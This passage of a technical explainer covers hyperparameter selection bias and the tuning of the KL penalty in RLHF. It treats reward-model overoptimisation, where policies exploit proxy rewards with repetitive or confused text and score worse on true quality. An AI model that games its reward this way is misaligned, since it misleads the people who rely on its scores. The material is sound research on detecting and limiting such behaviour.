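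Schneider and colleagues estimated how several factors affected the odds of overtuning in one collection of 14,400 searches, each with 500 random settings. Using 5,000 cases instead of 500 roughly halved the odds, and using five repeats of five-fold cross-validation instead of one held-out set cut them by nearly 40%. Of the four learning algorithms, the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, had the lowest odds. CatBoost, a much more flexible method based on decision trees, had odds about five times as high as the elastic net's.

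Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) mainly study the size of the inflation in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, two with images and three with language tasks, using eight architectures per benchmark. For each architecture, they made 30 random splits of the data and tried 30 random settings on each split. The settings included the learning rate, the random seed and weight decay, which is a ridge penalty for neural networks. They then chose one model by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set.

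Choosing on the test set gave a small but statistically significant increase in score for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. The average gain was between 0.08 and 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and between 1.0 and 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller dataset for recognising paraphrases. Both methods chose the same model in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons, but in only 12% of the MRPC comparisons. The best architecture on every benchmark was the same under either method.

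Fregonara and colleagues stress that the gain was usually smaller than the variation between repeated runs. That is reassuring about any single result, but over many results the variation averages out and the inflation does not, because it always goes in the same direction. Their searches were also short and random. A practitioner who uses earlier scores to decide what to try next could inflate the scores more.

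The evidence supports using an ordinary sweep to choose a setting, at least where one setting is clearly better or the held-out set is large. It is much weaker support for reporting the winning setting's score as its expected performance.

### Procedures for a fair estimate

The simplest remedy is a set of cases that plays no part in the selection:

1. Before any tuning, divide the data into a training set, a tuning set and a final set.
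2. Train a run at each coefficient, and choose one by its score on the tuning set.
3. Score only the chosen run on the final set, and report that score whether or not it is pleasing.

The final score is still noisy, but the selection doesn't bias it upwards. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017), in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, recommend also scoring the default settings on the final cases, which shows whether tuning helped at all. If the practitioner tries more coefficients after a disappointing result, the final set becomes another tuning set, and later scores on it can be biased upwards again.

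A small dataset may not have enough cases for three parts. Nested cross-validation lets every case serve for both training and final testing, by treating the whole sweep as part of the fitting:

1. Divide the data into K folds and set one aside.
2. Carry out a complete cross-validated sweep on the other folds, including the choice of coefficient and the final refit.
3. Score the resulting model on the fold set aside.
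4. Repeat this for every fold and average the scores.
5. Carry out the sweep on all the data to produce the model for use, and report the average from step 4 with it.

The inner sweeps may yield different coefficients, so the average describes the procedure rather than one particular model. The main drawback is the extra computation. Tsamardinos and colleagues count K²C + K + 1 fits for K folds and C coefficients. With five of each, that is 131 fits, against 26 for an ordinary cross-validated sweep.

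Their own method needs no extra fits. It starts from a table with a row for each held-out case and a column for each run, which the sweep has already produced:

1. Draw rows at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original table. About 37% of the original rows will be missing.
2. Find the run with the best average on the drawn rows.
3. Score that run on the missing rows.
4. Repeat several hundred times and average the scores from step 3.

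In simulations with 20 to 1,000 cases and 50 to 2,000 configurations, the uncorrected accuracy of the winning configuration was up to 17 percentage points too high, with the largest errors in the smallest samples. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap estimate was 1.3 points more pessimistic on average, and 3.4 in the worst case. That difference is small enough to accept when each run takes a lot of compute to train, and the bootstrap also works with a single held-out set.

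For a single held-out set, Guan gives an even simpler correction, which is to split the cases into two halves, find the best run on each half, and measure how much worse it scores on the other. The average drop estimates the inflation for half the data. Dividing by √2 adjusts it to the full set, because the inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. Guan tested a cross-validated version on 100 cases labeled by coin flips, so every model had a true error of 50%. With 2,000 useless input variables, the best validation error averaged 44.5%, and the correction raised it to 49.1%.

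All these methods assume that the practitioner fixed the list of candidates, or the rule for generating them, before looking at the scores. People often look at one sweep and then design the next around it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a reusable holdout for this situation. The practitioner never sees the held-out cases and can only send questions to an algorithm called Thresholdout:

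1. The practitioner submits a function that gives each case a number from 0 to 1, such as whether a model classifies it correctly.
2. The algorithm averages the function over the training set and over the held-out set.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01, plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the training average.
4. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with random noise added, and takes one from a fixed budget.
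5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

A practitioner whose models do not overfit learns almost nothing about the held-out set, and so can't adapt to its peculiarities. When a model does overfit, the noise added to the answer limits what it reveals about any single held-out case. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true average however the practitioner chose the questions. The number of held-out cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but it also grows with the budget, which is the number of times the method can detect overfitting before it stops answering.

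The theorem's constants are discouragingly large, though. For 100 questions, a budget of ten and answers within 0.05 of the truth with 95% probability, it requires about 55 million held-out cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,700 are enough for a list of 100 runs fixed in advance. The theorem is evidence that safe reuse is possible, but it is less useful as a guide to how much data a sweep needs. Repeated reuse may also do less damage than the worst case suggests. Fregonara and colleagues cite work that built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used benchmarks. Accuracy fell, but mostly because the new images differed from the old ones, and the models kept their ranking.

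### Many private entries on one leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one. It turns the votes into ratings with the same logistic formula that reward models use. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Most of the authors worked at Cohere, a competitor that also submits models to the Arena.

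To measure the effect, they entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's own models. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The uncertainty intervals were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference is ordinary noise, and a company can benefit from a second entry through noise alone. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would be rated roughly 20 points too high.

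Nobody outside Meta and the Arena can say how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues did not have the private scores. Their simulation doesn't give a clear estimate either, because they report the benefit as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The simulated versions also differed in quality, so part of the benefit came from finding a better model, which is the purpose of a sweep. A difference in quality may also explain part of the gap between two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

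Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Rating the chosen version only on votes cast after it was chosen would also remove the inflation, for the same reason a final set does.

### Errors that more data can and cannot reduce

Scoring every run on more cases would also reduce the winner's overstatement, because the standard error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. For ten equally good runs, the overstatement falls from 5.4 points at 200 cases to 2.7 at 800 and about 0.5 at 20,000.

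More votes make a score more precise, but they don't correct it if voters favor something other than the quality you want to measure. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. For someone who uses the Arena as a proxy for general ability, most of that gain is an overstatement.

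In a KL sweep, using more prompts does not reduce the reward model's systematic errors. A final test set, nested cross-validation, the bootstrap and the reusable holdout do not reduce them either, because they all apply the same reward model to different prompts.

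## Setting up a sweep of a KL penalty

In RLHF, two runs with the same penalty coefficient β can end up at quite different distances from the reference policy, because the outcome also depends on the reward scale, the learning rate, the length of training and the code that estimates the KL divergence. A sweep that ignores these factors may attribute their effects to β.

### The best policy at a given coefficient

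Lambert, in *Regularization*, derives the formula for the best policy in a few steps. Take a single prompt and write r(y) for the reward of answer y. Taking out a factor of −β turns the objective into

−β·E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].

The formula given earlier is, in symbols,

π_β(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms shows that log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β equals log π_β(y) + log Z. Putting that into the objective gives

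β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π_β and positive otherwise, so π_β is the best policy.

Any policy other than the optimal policy π_β falls short of the maximum objective by β times its KL divergence from π_β. Suppose training stops when the objective is 0.5 below its maximum. At β = 0.5 the trained policy is 1 nat from π_β, but at β = 0.01 it is 50 nats away. A small coefficient therefore leaves much more uncertainty about which policy training will produce, even when the optimiser gets equally close to the maximum.

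### The units of β

The objective subtracts β·KL from a reward, so β is in units of reward per nat, and a value can't be reused across projects with different reward scales. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler et al. (2019) dealt with this by shifting and scaling their reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's answers. This also kept the scale steady when they retrained the reward model during a run.

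Only the scale of the reward matters for β. A constant added to the reward of every answer to a prompt cancels in the normalizing constant Z, so the relevant spread is among answers to the same prompt. The overall variance can be large just because some prompts get higher scores than others. To carry a coefficient over from another project, one can sample several answers per prompt from each project's reference policy, measure the typical standard deviation within a prompt, and multiply β by the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old one. If β = 0.02 worked with a standard deviation of 0.5, the equivalent for a standard deviation of 2 is 0.08.

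The match is rough because at a small β the best policy depends mostly on the few highest-scoring answers. Two reward models with the same standard deviation may differ a lot in their highest scores, especially if one has heavy-tailed errors.

The training algorithm may rescale rewards too. GRPO, a common alternative to PPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the penalty is a separate term in the loss, β is then in standard deviations per nat, and doubling every reward changes nothing. But as the rewards within a group become more similar, the division magnifies the remaining differences, and the same β restrains the model less.

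### Choosing the grid

Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The best policy under the KL penalty reweights those answers by exp(r/β), which shifts the reward distribution up by 1/β and gives a KL divergence of 1/(2β²) from the reference policy.

| β | KL divergence of the best policy (nats) | Gain in average reward |
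|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.03 | 556 | 33 |

The bottom rows are not predictions, because few models can produce answers ten standard deviations above their average, and a run usually ends long before it gets that far. Still, the table shows why the values should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Dividing β by about 3 multiplies the divergence by about ten, whereas a grid of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 would put four of its five optima below 3.2 nats. The gain in the table equals √(2·KL), which has the same form as a finding from real training cited in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) that reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

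The grid should run from a value at which the model barely changes to one at which it clearly gets worse. Lambert lists signs that the model has got worse, such as repeated text, switches of language and many special characters. If the best run is at either end of the grid, the next value beyond it might have been better.

Published grids are often much narrower than this. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared the KL penalty with alternatives on small language models. It tested coefficients of 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.1 and 0.15 for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but only 0.05 and 0.1 for a model with 3 billion. The best value for the 1.5-billion model was 0.1, which had tested values on both sides. When a grid has only two values, the best one is always at an end. A narrow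 grid makes sense once a coarse sweep has found the right region.

Each value needs more than one random seed. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, as one would expect if very different policies can score almost equally well on the objective. Repeating only the reinforcement learning can miss much of the variation. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole process three times, including the initial fine-tuning and reward model training. With a KL penalty, the model beat the reference answers 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% of the time. Their own method outperformed the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points in the three repeats, so the win rate varied several times more between repeats than between methods. The best β for one reward model may not be the best for another trained the same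 way.

All the runs should last equally long, because at a small β the KL divergence may still be rising when training stops. Saving checkpoints during training requires only extra storage and shows how each run reached its final state. It also multiplies the number of candidates, but neighbouring checkpoints are so similar that selection inflates the best score less than it would with the same number of independent candidates. If the learning rate falls during training, a halfway checkpoint is an imperfect substitute for a run of half the length, because the shorter run would have finished at a lower rate.

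### Comparing runs at equal KL

A comparison at equal β shows which setting works best within one fixed recipe, but not whether the best-scoring run found better answers or only moved further from the reference policy. To distinguish these, one can plot the selection signal for every checkpoint against its measured KL divergence, with one curve per run. Where the curves for different β coincide, the coefficient has only affected how far along the same curve each run got.

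Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared nine training methods in this way, with five seeds each. They measured quality with a second reward model that was not used in policy updates. PPO's best score was 1.20 above the starting model's, at 27 nats, and GRPO's was 1.27 above, at 39 nats. A comparison after a fixed number of steps could have measured one method near its peak and the other past it.

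The learning rate and the number of steps matter most at small β, where the best policy is far from the reference policy and the final KL divergence depends mainly on how fast and how long the model trained. At large β the best policy is closer, and a stable run reaches it and stays there. The best learning rate can also differ between penalties. Ackermann and colleagues tried three rates and settled on 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the KL penalty and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for their own method. A full sweep of five coefficients, three learning rates and three seeds takes 45 runs, so people usually fix the learning rate first. If they tune it at only one β, though, the sweep may favour coefficients near that β.

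No one can compute the KL divergence exactly over all possible answers, so it has to be estimated. The simplest estimate samples answers from the trained model and averages log π(y) − log π_ref(y). Wang and colleagues use a steadier estimate called k3, which averages exp(z) − z − 1, where z = log π_ref(y) − log π(y). Suppose the trained model gives two tokens probability 0.5 each, and the reference policy gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The true divergence is 0.144 nats. The simple estimate is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while k3 is 0.19 and 0.09. Both average to 0.144, but k3 varies less and is never negative.

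The two estimates behave differently inside a loss. Code that differentiates k3 on sampled answers follows, on average, the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), with the two models swapped. That penalises the model more for moving away from the reference policy's answers than for producing answers the reference policy would rarely give, and π_β is no longer the optimum. Differentiating the simple estimate in the same way gives a gradient that averages to zero, so it applies no penalty, although the estimate works as intended when the code subtracts it from the reward. The right β also depends on whether the program sums the log-ratios over tokens or averages them. For a 100-token answer, β must be 100 times larger with averaging to give the same penalty.

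### Letting the coefficient change during training

Ziegler and colleagues' remedy for runs that ended at different divergences was to choose a target KL and let β adjust. After each update t they computed the relative error and changed β in proportion:

e_t = clip((KL_t − KL_target)/KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t·(1 + 0.1·e_t).

With a KL target of 8 nats and a current value of 12, the relative error is 0.5. Clipping reduces it to 0.2, which raises β by 2%. That is the largest increase allowed in one step, so doubling β takes at least 35 steps. If the run settles at 8 nats, it ends up near the policy that some fixed β would have given, so the practitioner has chosen a KL target instead of β. This is convenient because a target in nats keeps its meaning when the reward scale changes. However, 8 nats may still be a poor target, and a weak reward model may become unreliable at a lower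 KL than a strong one.

The starting value can also matter. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control but still searched over initial coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4. It also discarded runs whose final KL exceeded 20 nats, because larger values had coincided with repetitive text that exploited the reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive coefficient starting at 0.05 gained reward at first and then lost some of it, since the model had moved so far that the KL term dominated. A slow controller can easily produce this pattern, because β is still low while the model drifts, and it keeps rising afterwards.

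Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023 to set a threshold on the reward instead. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one reward model, in which training minimises the KL divergence while requiring the reward to reach a chosen level. A multiplier μ on the reward rises when the reward is below that level and falls when it is above it. For positive μ, maximising μ·r − KL is equivalent to maximising r − KL/μ, so learning μ amounts to learning the penalty coefficient β = 1/μ.

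The threshold comes from plotting reward against gold score in earlier runs with no KL penalty. The gold score is the output of a gold reward model, a separate model that stands in for the true objective, and the threshold is the reward beyond which this score stops improving. But anyone with a gold model could use it to choose β directly, and without one there is no obvious way to set the threshold.

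Other constrained methods handle several goals. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximises a safety score while keeping a helpfulness score above −0.647. The algorithm learned how heavily to weight helpfulness. On test data, the helpfulness score rose from −0.887 for the reference policy to −0.629 for the trained policy, which met the threshold, and the safety score also improved. But the threshold and the KL coefficient of 0.3 were both set in advance. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) also takes its minimum scores as given. A minimum score may be easier to justify than a coefficient when it reflects a real requirement, such as a permitted rate of unsafe answers, but a score of −0.647 on a learned scale has no such meaning by itself.

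A schedule changes the penalty at set times. One way to do this is a reference reset, which replaces the reference policy with the current model so that the KL divergence starts again from zero. If each round reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty coefficient. After k rounds the total factor is exp(kr/β), the same as for a single run with coefficient β/k. Five rounds at 0.3 should therefore match one run at 0.06.

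Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, scored by a gold reward model. After 1,200 steps, the two approaches had reached similar training rewards, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold score. Lowering β on the equivalent schedule while keeping the original reference policy did better than a fixed β but worse than resets. They suggest that long rounds with resets lead to flatter regions of the reward, where small changes to the policy alter its score less and the reward model is more accurate. The experiment at least shows that two runs with the same theoretical optimum can differ in quality.

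Resets add more settings to choose. Ackermann and colleagues searched over β from 0.2 to 0.4 for the summaries and reset every 200 steps. Longer rounds worked better but took more computation. Each further round weakens the effective penalty, so the number of rounds largely replaces β as the control on the penalty's strength.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the policy straight to pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its β multiplies the change in the log-odds between the two answers, relative to the reference policy. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, let β vary from pair to pair:

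1. Estimate the log-odds that training with β/(1 + ε) and with β/(1 − ε) would have given.
2. If the log-odds of the preferred answer rise steadily as β falls, use the smaller value for this pair. If they rise steadily as β grows, use the larger one. Otherwise leave β alone.
3. After each batch, make the average of these values the new starting point.

The estimates use only the current model and the reference policy, both of which DPO already evaluates. Lee and colleagues report better results than DPO with a fixed β, but the user still picks the initial β and ε, and the rule uses only the preference data. If the labellers preferred long answers for bad reasons, the rule can adapt to that preference as readily as to a sound one.

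### Approximating a sweep without retraining

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it requires no reinforcement learning. Increasing n has much the same effect as lowering β, and the KL divergence is easy to calculate.

Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the reference policy's answers that score below it. If there are no ties, u is uniform for a single sample, and the highest of n samples has density n·u^(n−1). Best-of-n therefore makes an answer of rank u more probable by a factor of n·u^(n−1), and

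KL = E[log n + (n − 1)·log u].

The average of log u for the best of n samples is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With ties, the true value can only be lower. The table compares the average gain with the highest gain any policy could achieve at the same divergence, again for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Highest possible gain |
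|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

With best-of-n sampling, a practitioner can reuse one batch of 256 answers per prompt for every smaller n, and so see how the selection signal changes over the first few nats before training anything. Beyond that, the method quickly becomes impractical. Reaching 8 nats takes about 8,100 samples per prompt, and reaching 30 nats, roughly where Wang and colleagues' methods peaked, would take nearly 30 trillion.

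Liu and colleagues' decoding-time realignment gets further by starting from one trained model. Since π_β is the reference policy times exp(r/β), the ratio π_β/π_ref contains the reward, and raising it to a power λ gives the best policy for a different coefficient:

π_{β/λ}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·(π_β(y)/π_ref(y))^λ.

Normalising this over all possible answers is impossible in practice, so the method applies it one token at a time. It takes the logits, the scores that each model turns into token probabilities, and uses λ times the trained model's plus (1 − λ) times the reference policy's. Suppose the reference policy gives two tokens equal probability, and a model trained at β = 0.1 gives the first 80%. With λ = 2, which stands for β = 0.05, the first token gets 94%; with λ = 0.5, for β = 0.2, it gets 67%. (Lee and colleagues use the same mixture to estimate the effect of changing β in DPO.)

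In one example, Liu and colleagues asked a chat model how to make a fake credit card. The model gave instructions at λ = 0, strongly advised against it at λ = 1, and refused in increasingly garbled text at λ = 10. They found that realigned models behaved very much like models trained afresh at the corresponding β. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so they suggest using the method to find promising values and then retraining only at those.

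The formula assumes that the trained model is the best policy at its β. If training stopped too early for that to be true, the mixture of the trained and reference models is not generally the best policy at β/λ. Values of λ above 1 also extrapolate beyond the trained model and amplify any accidental effects of training. Retraining at the chosen coefficient is therefore a sensible check, particularly when it is much smaller than the original β.

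### Training without a KL term

Lambert describes a KL penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026. Adaptive control of the penalty coefficient has largely disappeared. In the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert notes that TRL, a widely used training library, has deleted its adaptive controller, and that the open-instruct code now uses a fixed β of 0.05.

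Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty when the reward is verifiable, meaning that a program checks the answer, for example against the known solution to a maths problem. Lambert reports that the GLM-5 team removed it to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. His main explanation is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, his group found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe has β = 0.

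Ackermann and colleagues' test accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, show how much the source of the reward matters.

| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
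| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule-based check, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and barely lowered the larger model's. With a language model as judge, training made the larger model far worse unless it included a penalty. The 8-point drop may partly reflect a poor choice of β, since Ackermann and colleagues reused 0.05 from their RLHF experiments without tuning it for the new reward.

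Verifiable rewards can still be misleading. On a harder set of maths problems, training for 1,000 steps with no KL penalty kept improving accuracy on the easiest questions, but accuracy on the hardest group peaked at 15.2% after 250 steps and then fell to 14.3%. That drop is small, but accuracy also fell on groups of intermediate difficulty.

Long tasks with many tool calls have also changed what developers want to restrain. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, and the model may have changed between the start and end of a long task. In TMax, instabilities grew after ten turns and were absent below five. Recent recipes therefore limit how far the model in training may drift from the one that generated the data, for instance by ignoring tokens whose probabilities under the two differ by more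 than a threshold, which developers must also set.

Some researchers drop the KL term even with a learned reward model. Ackermann and colleagues replace it with a penalty on the size of the gradient, but in their RLHF experiments they had to tune its strength just as they had to tune β. Wang and colleagues instead add a bonus that hedges against errors in the reward model and grows with the measured KL divergence. Their best version reached a gain of 1.43 on the held-out reward model, compared with 1.27 for plain GRPO. They tuned the bonus on validation data scored by a stronger reward model than the one used in training. Someone also has to decide when to stop training, because quality still fell once the model had drifted too far.

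## When the only check is the reward being optimised

Suppose a language model can give only three answers to a prompt, and a practitioner can compare the runs of a KL sweep only by the reward model's scores. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Probability under the reference policy | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.299 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | 3 | −5 |

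The reward model is exactly right about A and B, which make up 99.9% of the reference policy's answers. The best policy at coefficient β multiplies each probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. At β = 1 the products are 0.70, 0.813 and 0.020, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.457, 0.530 and 0.013. Here are four runs, each trained to its optimum:

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Probability of C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
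|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.4% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 12% | 1.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 6.0 | 91% | 2.81 | −4.4 |

The reference policy has a true value of 0.29, so the first two runs improve on it. The best possible coefficient is about 0.88. But as proved earlier, the proxy reward is always highest at the smallest coefficient, so selecting by it keeps the run with coefficient 0.25, which is by far the worst of the four.

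The proxy column does not show this problem, because it would be identical if C were really worth 3. In that case, the reward model would be right about every answer and 0.25 would be the best choice. Checking the reward model on 200 answers sampled from the reference policy would probably not help either, because there is an 82% chance that the sample would contain no C.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) explain in *Iterative Data Smoothing* how a reward model can acquire an error like this. They consider three answers with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the usual logistic model, that single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the worse answer. If it does, raising the third answer's learned reward further above the first's always lowers the standard training loss. Fully minimising the loss would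 give the third answer an infinite lead, and no finite β could then keep the policy away from it. Real training stops sooner, but still leaves a lead that is much too large. Their remedy gradually replaces the recorded labels with the reward model's own predicted probabilities, so that a pair with very few comparisons has little influence.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring how far a proxy departs from the true objective takes many evaluations at many stages of training, which is expensive with human raters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a large reward model stand in for people:

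1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold reward model.
2. They generated pairs of answers and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, which gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons. They kept 10% of these for validation.
3. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.
4. They optimised a language model against each proxy, with PPO or best-of-n sampling, and recorded both scores as the KL divergence grew.

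*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the design by comparing a small model that imitates a large one to a real reward model that imitates people's much more complicated judgement. But Gao and colleagues point out that reward models may share errors with one another, and that the experiment leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what they really want.

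The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For example, one question in the best-of-n experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, slightly above the sponge's. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the scores for a single question do not follow the smooth curve in the averages.

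### Where the gold score peaks

Gao and colleagues found simple formulas for the average gold score. They write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and R for the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d).

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. (The paper calls them α and β, but that β is a fitted number and has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient.)

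The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning it is a − b·log d − b, which gives

d* = exp(a/b − 1),

and putting that back into the formula gives a peak height of b·d*. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, d* is about 4.5, so the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

| b (with a = 0.5) | KL divergence at the peak (nats) | Gold score at the peak |
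|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 0.68 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 0.15 | 106 | 1.55 |

A small change in b moves the peak a long way, because b is inside an exponential. The gold score returns to its starting level when log d = a/b, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For the middle row, that is 148 nats.

Fitting b requires gold scores. Gao and colleagues tried to model the proxy scores as well but found no satisfactory formula. At high KL, the proxy score seemed to grow roughly linearly with d, so it would not show where the gold score starts to fall.

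"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats of KL divergence), and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula had no such test, because the paper chose it after seeing the data. It also can't hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

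Under reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for proxy reward models of every size, and b was smaller for larger ones, so larger proxies could be optimised further before the gold score peaked. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

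The true objective peaks at different KL divergences in different projects, so a stopping point from one project is a poor guide to the next, even within one family of models. A post by OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Wang and colleagues' PPO and GRPO runs, described earlier, peaked at 27 and 39 nats. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which studies an entropy bonus as a replacement for the KL penalty, found that the KL divergence of models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters grew steadily without immediate collapse, while a model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely overoptimised at similar values.

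### Human judges and direct preference methods

The rise and fall also appears when people do the judging. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, trained policies at a range of KL coefficients against one reward model and asked labellers to compare the summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the labellers' preferences were anti-correlated with the predictions. Ranking the most heavily optimised policies by reward would therefore tend to be worse than picking at random. One known bias of the reward model was towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

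Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can still over-optimise, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β each, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As β decreased and the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model had the largest KL divergence at a given β and got worse almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

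Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that it follows this particular formula.

Rafailov and colleagues also looked for a warning in the training statistics. A DPO-trained policy implies a reward for each answer, so they could measure how often the preferred answer in a pair got the higher reward. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss was no more informative, so using either statistic to choose β from a sweep would have been little better than guessing.

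A weak penalty doesn't always cause this decline. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) swept β for several methods of this kind and scored the results with a gold reward model. Its variant of DPO, which reweights the training examples, showed no overoptimisation even at low β, and its KL divergence stayed much lower than the other methods'.

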